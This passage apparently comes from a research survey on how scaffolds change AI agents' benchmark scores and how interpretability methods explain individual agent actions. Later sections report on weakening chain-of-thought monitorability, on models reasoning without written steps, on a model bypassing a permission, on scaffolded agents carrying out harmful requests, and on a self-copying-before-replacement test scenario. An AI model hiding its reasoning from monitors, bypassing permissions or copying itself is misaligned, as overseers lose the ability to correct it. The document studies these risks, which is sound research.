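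In February 2026, the evaluation organisation METR compared its default scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex. It measured each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions, rates them and takes the highest-rated one. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

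METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas the agents in its tests worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present.

*MedicalHarness* falls between these extremes. It tests each of five models with each of five scaffolds on 107 tasks, with three runs per task, for a total of 8,025 runs. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%. In data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40%.

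In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on 139 of them, using ReAct and two more structured scaffolds. In *planner-then-executor*, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In *planner-actor-rater*, it also reviews its progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater.

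That figure leaves out runs interrupted by a faulty connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds to 14 points. In Starace's tests, ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts in the statistical analysis. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools rather than from planning or review.

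### How different the scaffolds are

The studies disagree partly because they compared different ranges of scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two basic loops, and METR compared four scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues included a scaffold with no way to recover from errors.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, studied how much each component of a scaffold matters, using the 32 possible combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored an average of 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1 with combinations that included tool use, and 0.043 with those that didn't.

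Liu divided the credit using Shapley values. A component's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it to each possible combination of the other components. Tool use accounted for 70% of the sum of the absolute values, and planning had a negative value. Over ten repetitions, tool use alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177. On school mathematics, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which scored 43%, while all five components scored 24%. Adding components can make an agent worse, and the best set depends on the task. The components were mostly extra instructions in the prompt, and each run had at most four steps, so they may behave differently in agents that work for hours.

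Scores can differ between simple scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting to switch among four simple scaffolds moved GPT-4o's success rate from 40% to 67%. The difference is four tasks out of 15, so chance could account for some of it, but ReAct was the worst of the four scaffolds for all three models tested.

### Failing to finish and failing to reason

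A low score may mean that the agent reasoned badly or that it never delivered an answer. *MedicalHarness* separates the two for clinical calculations and patient histories. The share of runs with a usable answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points across scaffolds. The ZeroClaw scaffold, for example, hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs with Qwen3.6-35B. On questions answered under every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. In these tasks, the scaffold mostly affected whether the model's work reached the answer file.

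*MedicalHarness* tests individual mechanisms with a scaffold whose parts can be switched off. Without summaries of old history, Qwen exceeded its input limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell by 39 points. In another test, Qwen had to find its tools through a search function. It found them but then called them by name, which this scaffold did not allow. It made such calls in 95 of 96 calculation runs and used three times as many tokens to reach the same score.

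Differences in how often runs finish don't fully explain why a model's score varies between scaffolds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V4 Flash ended normally with a result ready for scoring in 91% to 94% of runs, averaged over four benchmarks, in each of four scaffolds. Yet its score on one of those benchmarks, a test of planning over long histories, ranged from 21% to 51% depending on the scaffold. On simulated office work lasting several days, Kimi K2.7 scored higher in a scaffold where it finished fewer runs. It completed every run normally in Codex CLI and scored 12 out of 100, but completed only 53% normally in DeepAgents and scored 59.

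Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause and found that Kimi sometimes generated a stated intention to act but no action or visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in the Pi CLI scaffold, where Kimi also scored 12, and never in DeepAgents or OpenCode. Within Pi CLI, however, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so something else must have lowered the scores of both groups.

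The largest gap Yao and colleagues found also has more than one cause. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a scaffold that has no tool for reading text files. Qwen repeatedly tried to call one anyway, while other models used Goose's command line instead. But these calls occurred in only 33 of the 261 tasks the researchers inspected, too few to account for a gap of 39 points. In some other Goose tasks, Qwen worked out the main decisions but then kept reconsidering the details without writing a plan or carrying it out. That failure is hard to attribute to format or reasoning alone.

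### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

If scaffolds mainly compensate for a model's weaknesses, their effect should shrink as models improve. Liu's results are consistent with this. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in the study, agents with one to five components all scored between 0.395 and 0.398 on the document questions. In Yao and colleagues' grid, models with higher average scores also had scores that varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

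How much the scaffold matters depends on what counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in that grid, and its average varied little between scaffolds. But the share of tasks on which it met every requirement ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes. A strong model may get most of a task right in any scaffold but still need a suitable one to complete it.

Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but found this only on the easier questions. With interrupted runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on those questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. One explanation is that Opus could answer most of the easier questions in any scaffold, so a better scaffold had more room to help on the harder ones. If so, the scaffold's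 effect shrinks as a task becomes easy for a model and returns when people give the model harder tasks.

### Models trained inside a scaffold

Developers can train a model inside the scaffold they expect it to use. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, though they can't confirm it from their data. Other results show that models don't generally do better in their developer's own scaffold. METR found that Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct as in Claude Code. None of the three OpenAI models in Yao and colleagues' main grid did best in Codex, although two did on a smaller set of tasks with images and other media.

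Experiments that control the training show that a model can come to depend on a particular scaffold. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) trained models on simple web tasks in one scaffold and then moved them to others. Changing how a task was presented could make a trained model fail on most tasks, even when the best action at every step stayed the same. *CoTrace* (2026) developed a model and its scaffold together. After supervised training, the model solved 24.7% of a set of software tasks in an unfamiliar scaffold and 35.0% in the one developed with it. It ended 155 tasks without submitting any code change in the unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 64 in the other.

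When a model was trained together with a scaffold in the *JoMoHa* experiments, its success rate on household tasks without the scaffold fell from 82.5% to 48.0%. The drop in performance from removing the scaffold after training would therefore combine the help that the scaffold gives with the ability that the model has lost. A similar problem arises when researchers remove the search from a game agent whose policy prior learned from that search.

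Training in several scaffolds seems to reduce a model's dependence on its scaffold, but not eliminate it. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a small Qwen model using variants of one scaffold. The model did better than models trained by other methods, even in Claude Code and OpenClaw, where it had not been trained, but it scored lower there than in its original scaffold.

### What a share of variance cannot locate

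A part that every agent in a grid has in common contributes nothing to the variance. If all the scaffolds provide a command line, the command line explains none of the variance, even though most of the agents might fail without it. The same is true of an ability that all the models share, such as reading English.

A part of the scaffold can also change what the agent does without much effect on its score. When *MedicalHarness* removed planning from its adjustable scaffold, Qwen's average score on clinical calculations fell by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the number of runs that ended without the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96, and timeouts doubled.

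A scaffold can have a large effect on an agent's score even when the model does the reasoning. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% in Starace's planner-then-executor scaffold and about 69% in ReAct. A variance decomposition attributes this difference to the scaffold and its interaction with the model, but Gemini both wrote the plan and carried it out. The scaffold's code had Gemini write a plan first and then showed it that plan in a fresh prompt. Gemini chose the steps in the plan, so explaining why the agent searched for a particular name would still require studying the prompt and the network.

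The same improvement can also come from either the model or the scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) compares two ways of improving a model at modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. One adds a scaffold that searches through possible steps and checks them with a verifier. The other trains the model to write out longer reasoning. The trained model matched and eventually exceeded the accuracy of the model with the scaffold. Two agents with equal scores on these problems could therefore reach their answers differently, one through a search that anyone can read in the code and the other through computation inside the network and the text it writes.

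## Explaining a language agent's run from its network, its text and its code

A share of variance describes many agents across many tasks, so to explain why one agent took a particular action, a researcher needs evidence from that run. This evidence can include the model's activations, the reasoning it wrote, the results its tools returned, and the scaffold's memory, code and logs.

### One action and its possible causes

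The search for a 2022 Tesla mentioned earlier took place on the website of the car dealer CarMax. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues report in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed typing "Tesla Model 3" into a nonexistent box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". A valid action would have been to click the "Shop" link and browse the cars for sale.

The scaffold had turned the page into a list of possible actions, limited to clicking, scrolling, typing and hovering, and put that list into the prompt. Many agents also write a plan before they act, which adds another possible cause. For each possible cause, a researcher could save the prompt at this step, change one thing and run the step again:

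| Where a cause may lie | In the CarMax example | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | The page the browser returned | Give the "Shop" link a clearer name |
| Scaffold rules | The four types of action and the format of the list | Present the same actions in another format |
| Stored memory | The record of earlier actions | Remove or replace one entry |
| Written reasoning | A plan written before the action | Replace the plan and let the model continue |
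| Activations | The network's state just before it writes the action | Patch or steer them with the prompt unchanged |

The effects these tests measure can overlap, so they can't be added up like shares of a total. Everything in the prompt affects the action through the activations, so an edit to the activations may correct the action even if the format of the list caused the mistake.

### What circuit analysis assumes

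A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers have found circuits mostly in short, controlled tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet" or "The keys to the cabinet". The two phrases differ in one word, so researchers can copy activations from the network's run on one phrase into its run on the other and look for the components that change the verb.

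Aghzal and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this method. *Localizability* means that a few components or input positions are responsible for the behaviour. *Stationarity* means that the input stays comparable between measurements. *Closed system* means that nothing outside the network affects the outcome. The experiments on Leela's look-ahead came close to meeting all three, because large effects appeared at particular squares, the chess positions were fixed and the search was switched off.

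Each of these assumptions holds less well for language agents. An action may depend on many parts of a long prompt, and the prompt changes after every action. A mistake may have no visible effect for several steps, so a researcher who studies the step where the run failed may be studying the wrong one. The same computation can also succeed on a website one day and fail the next because the site has changed.

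The difficulty depends on the type of failure. Existing methods can often handle what Aghzal and colleagues call surface-level failures, such as a missing closing bracket in an otherwise valid action. Trajectory-level failures are errors in the agent's plan. In one example, every action was well formed, but the agent searched Google and ended up on Wikipedia when the task was to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com.

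### Looking for the cause of the invented actions

Aghzal and colleagues count the invented search box as a trajectory-level failure because it reflects a strategy that doesn't suit the site. The most commonly invented elements were ones such as "Search", "Explore" and "Find". But each case is a single action, so their experiments test localizability more directly than they test how errors develop over a run.

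The researchers first used actions from 300 episodes to look for individual components that could turn a valid action into an invented one. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer by ten and added noise to each attention head, one at a time. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invented actions, but not the kind the researchers wanted to explain. Amplifying layer 15, for example, produced a meaningless string beginning "VAR-1000000000", whereas the unaltered model invented plausible names for things that weren't there.

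Next, they changed several components together. Earlier research had reduced false statements by strengthening attention heads, which bring in information from the prompt, and weakening feed-forward layers. The best combination they found tripled the output of all the heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions but turned 2.4% of the valid ones into errors. Valid actions were about twice as common, so these rates would mean about 60 corrections and 34 new errors over the 2,071 actions.

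Activation patching did identify the list of actions as a cause. After corrupting the input, the researchers restored the original activations at the list's positions in layer 27, which recovered up to 0.36 of the lost probability. Restoring those at the task description recovered less than 0.02. These results don't show which property of the list led the model to invent a search box.

Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and worked much better than scaling components. When the researchers changed the list from JSON to a numbered format, steering corrected only 58% and still spoiled 7% of the valid actions. They conclude that the direction is tied to the format. It also seems to contain something more general, since it still corrected more than half of the errors.

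Steering worked even though single components gave weak results, so a computation can be spread over many components and still have a direction that researchers can use to control it. But knowing that direction doesn't explain why the model chose a search box over the "Shop" link. Most shopping sites have a search box, so the model may be acting as if it were on a typical site instead of the one in its prompt. A researcher could test this by comparing how often the model invents page elements on sites with usual and unusual layouts.

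The study covers one fairly small model and one kind of task. Stronger models have also invented page elements when limited to the same four actions, but their inventions may have different internal causes.

### Reading success and failure from activations

Researchers can also use probes to follow an agent through a whole task. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert runs in two text-based simulations. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out simple experiments, such as testing whether an object conducts electricity. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks.

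The researchers needed to label each step as successful or failing, although a run's result is only known at the end. They therefore had the agent finish the task several times from the same point and averaged the final rewards:

r(t) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

R₁ to R_N are the rewards from N continuations after step *t*. A statistical method called conformal prediction then compared r(t) with a reference set of successful and failing steps. A step received a label only if its reward fitted one group and not the other. If new steps come from the same distribution as the reference steps, the method keeps the rate of each kind of labelling error below a chosen limit, here 10%.

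Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each step to predict these labels. For the four layers they report, accuracy in ScienceWorld ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar types of task. On unfamiliar types, it ranged from 73% to 100%, apart from one score of 50%. In ALFWorld, it ranged from 60% to 95%. They suggest that ScienceWorld gave better results because it rewards partial progress, which makes the labels more precise.

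These scores probably rest on few cases. At step 7 on the familiar tasks, for example, one layer scored 83% and the other three scored 92%, which would match 10 and 11 right answers out of 12. The labelling rule also leaves out steps with ambiguous rewards, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. The probes were already 95% to 100% accurate at step 2, when the agent had barely begun, so they may partly have been detecting difficult tasks rather than the agent's mistakes.

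The researchers also steered the agent towards success at step 3 of its ScienceWorld runs, but this was much less effective at preventing failure than the probes were at predicting it. Steering raised performance by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for best-of-n sampling and 6.8% for the best training method tested.

### Whether activation readings add to the transcript

A probe may find information in an agent's activations that a reader could also get from its text. Prasad and colleagues' factuality probes found more than the text provided, since they chose corrections more accurately than the same model's written grades did. To find out whether activations help explain behaviour, a researcher has to compare explanations made with and without them.

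Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a project at Anthropic. They judged an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, the language model Gemma made an error in code for generating a random number. If misleading parameter names caused the error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

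Their system, CHIVE, finds and tests such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour recurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. The researchers know the measured effect of each edit, but they don't treat the explanation as ground truth.

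Other agents then tried to predict these effects. Each predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the transcript, the behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some could also make five queries about the target model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in sentences) or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations).

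None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three model families, and it didn't change after several attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. All three tools had helped investigators in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned.

The tools sometimes helped in individual cases. For the random-number error, the natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably generating an integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. Other readings missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that the feature caused the behaviour.

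CHIVE's cases are only weakly agentic. Most involve simple behaviour, such as a coding mistake or an unusual choice in a short story, and each experiment measures responses to an edited prompt. None of the examples Karvonen and colleagues describe depends on a long series of actions in a changing environment. They point out that more complex behaviour might have clearer internal representations, but they don't find the failure on simple cases encouraging.

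The predictors could only read activations, so the result doesn't count against patching or steering. It also doesn't cover every use of the reading tools. For example, Anthropic uses them in its published safety evaluations to judge whether a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues note that the claim that a model saw the bypass as legitimate is reassuring mainly because it suggests the model would not otherwise have bypassed the permission. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them.

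With a single prompt, anyone who can sample the model can try the edit and see the result. Trying it on an agent that has worked for hours on live websites may be expensive or impossible, so a tool that could predict the result would be more useful there.

### Written reasoning as part of the computation

When a model writes reasoning before it acts, the text becomes part of the input from which it computes the action. For a prompt *c*, reasoning *r* and action *a*, the probability of the action is

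P(a | c) = Σ P(r | c) · P(a | c, r)

The sum runs over all the texts the model might write. The first factor is how likely the model is to write a particular text, and the second is how likely it is to take the action after that text.

A researcher can test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its actions by sampling several reasoning texts from the same prompt, then sampling many actions after each. Suppose the agent deletes a file in 90% of continuations after one text and 10% after another. The prompt is the same, and the network's activations depend only on the prompt and the text, so the text must account for the difference. If the agent deletes the file half the time after either text, the choice between them doesn't affect how often this happens.

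If the model reaches the same plan every time, resampling can't show whether the plan affects the action, so the researcher has to edit the plan and see whether the action changes. But the model may correct an inserted mistake that it would never have written itself. In both tests, the effect may also come from something other than the text's meaning. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would show whether extra text alone is enough to produce the effect.

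Reasoning can affect an action and still leave out an important influence. A standard test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The hint may lead the model to write an argument for B, which may then lead it to answer B. The argument is a cause of the answer, but a reader who sees only the argument won't know about the hint's influence. To detect that influence, the researcher has to remove the hint and sample new reasoning.

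Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The training included no hints, but both models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text gave weaker, mixed results. Training can therefore improve a model's account of what influenced it, but researchers still need experiments to check that account.

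Written reasoning is often useful even when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* tests whether a program that checks an agent for misbehaviour (a monitor) can detect properties of the agent's behaviour. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually more informative. The leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

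The connection between reasoning and output also depends on training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a fixed prompt is

I = Σ P(r) · P(a | r) · log₂ [P(a | r) / P(a)]

In the file-deletion example, if the two texts are equally common, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It is zero if the agent deletes the file half the time after either text. It is also zero if the agent always takes the same action, even if editing the plan would change that action.

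The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. In other models, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. Because the method changes the model, it can make only future runs easier to explain.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

A model can also do more of its reasoning inside the network, where the transcript doesn't record it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

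AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Part of the cause appears to be general progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Developers want lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable, so this effect is likely to continue.

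Some changes to a network's design have the same effect because they add computation between one written word and the next. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers repeatedly within a forward pass. The Sokoban networks similarly run their layers three times before each action.

Researchers also measure how well a model can control the content of its reasoning when instructed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at this. Larger models were somewhat better, but control declined with more post-training and longer reasoning. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control, so the effect of post-training seems to depend on how developers do it. OpenAI describes both control and the ability to reason without writing the steps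 down as imperfect measures of monitorability.

The mathematics results show what models can do without written steps, but not how often agents leave out reasoning when they are free to write it. A long task also requires an agent to pass information through its history, notes and files, which people can read. For a single action, though, the absence of written reasoning is no longer good evidence that the choice was simple.

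### What the scaffold's log explains

The scaffold's part in a run is easier to record. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should design agents to be interpretable from the start, including how the agents set goals and interact with their environment. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), who all work at the agent developer Amigo AI, tested a scaffold designed this way.

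The agents had to work out which objects activate a machine. At first, for example, the machine might respond only when objects A and B were both present. After a set number of activations, the rule changed without notice, and the agent had to find the new one.

The full scaffold guides Claude Sonnet 4.5 through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the answer. It also runs monitors, one of which looks for a change of rule. After at least ten steps, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the recent messages and scores from 0 to 10 how strongly they suggest a change. A score of 6 or more activates the monitor, and the scaffold then adds a stage for investigating the change, notifies Sonnet and logs the event.

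In five datasets with 136 such events, the agent never found the new rule unless the monitor had been activated first. Once it was, the agent found the rule in 90.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Alderete and colleagues conclude that the event is necessary and nearly sufficient for the agent to adapt.

Their own comparisons don't support the word "necessary". They also tested Sonnet with only a description of the task, and with the four stages but no monitors. In the hardest version, each agent had 50 attempts and the new rule required three objects together:

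| Agent | Correct overall | Answered before seeing any effect of the change | Correct after seeing an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 70% | 14% | 73.3% |
| Four stages | 68% | 28% | 93.9% |
| Four stages and monitors | 90% | 6% | 95.3% |

Without monitors, the four-stage agent still found the new rule in 93.9% of the cases where it had seen evidence of a change. Adding monitors raised this by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The monitors mainly stopped the agent from answering too early. A likely reason for the perfect record in the logs is that strong evidence of a change both activates the monitor and helps Sonnet find the new rule.

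The log shows when the scaffold added a stage, what notice it sent and what Sonnet did next. The researchers had to remove the monitors and repeat the task to learn whether the notice made a difference. The log also doesn't show why Haiku gave a particular score, because the score comes from a second network.

An agent can detect a problem without being able to solve it. In another version, the right objects activated the machine only 70% of the time. The monitor for unreliable results triggered in 77% of these runs, but the agent with monitors was right in only 73.3% of these runs, compared with 76.7% for the other two agents.

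### Finding the step where a run failed

A failed run may contain dozens of reasonable actions and one serious mistake. Chaduvula and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods used runs from a simulated airline service desk and a set of web research tasks. A language model checked the full record of each run against a list of requirements, such as using tools correctly and recovering from errors, without being given the outcome.

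Failed runs were 2.7 times as likely as successful ones to contain an inconsistency in how the agent tracked the state of its task. Chaduvula and colleagues report that such an inconsistency reduces the probability of success by 49%. The link may not be entirely causal, because harder tasks could produce both more inconsistencies and more failures. A researcher could test for a causal effect by correcting the agent's record of the state and continuing the run from there.

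The researchers also tried attribution methods, which estimate how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. These gave stable results on an ordinary classification task. On the agents' runs, they could show which types of behaviour were associated with success overall, but could not identify which requirement a particular run had violated. The language model's review could, although its judgements may be wrong. The researchers recommend checking an agent's stated intentions against its logged actions, since its reasoning is only self-reported.

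Kaur and colleagues' step rewards suggest a more direct way to find the mistake. In one of their ALFWorld runs, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It went to the toilet and began searching the shelves, but then tried to use a drawer that didn't exist. Suppose continuations succeed 80% of the time after the first and second steps, 30% after the third and fourth, and never after the fifth. An investigator should start at the third step, where the success rate drops most, even though the run could still succeed until the fifth.

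The estimates need many continuations. With 20 from each step, an estimate of a true 50% success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to detect small drops. Even so, a 30-step run would require 600 continuations, each starting from an exact copy of the environment. Simulations allow this, but live websites usually don't.

The success rates also depend on the agent, because a mistake that a stronger model would easily recover from may be decisive for a weaker one. Once the decisive step is known, changing the tool result, memory, written reasoning or scaffold rule at that step can help show which of them contributed.

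### From a model's answers to an agent's behaviour

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than examining its runs. Many safety tests briefly describe a situation and ask the model to judge an action or choose one. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers poorly predict what an agent built on the same model will do.

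Their argument rests on four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue, while an agent may have to notice the issue among emails, chat messages and files. The questionnaire often offers a few fixed answers, while an agent can combine many small actions. An agent also reacts to the results of its actions over time. Its scaffold changes how the model processes information by adding planning prompts and memory.

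One of their examples is a direct question about whether a model would secretly copy itself after learning that it is about to be replaced. The agent's version contains lunch plans, a fire-safety document, office gossip and an email announcing a routine update, but it does not include the question or any statement that copying is an option.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite an experiment in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests inside a scaffold. In another, standard safety training made a badly behaved model act well in conversation but not in agentic tasks. These results bear directly on the argument because they concern what the agents chose to do. Some of the other evidence shows only that scaffolds make models more capable, which can happen without changing which tasks the models are willing to do. For example, a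 simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

A defender of questionnaires can reply that answers don't need to match behaviour exactly to be useful. Psychologists use short questions to measure traits such as extraversion, and check whether the answers correlate with what people do. A model questionnaire could be validated in the same way if models with safer answers also behaved more safely as agents, across many models and scaffolds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that whether answers generalise in this way is still an open empirical question. Until someone shows such a correlation for a particular questionnaire, its results are weak evidence about agents.

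They limit their criticism to behavioural tests and expect that it mostly won't apply to tests that examine a model's internals. Aghzal and colleagues' steering results suggest that part of it applies to those tests too. The steering direction came from the network's activations, but it worked less well when the format of the action list changed. A probe trained in one scaffold therefore needs retesting in another.
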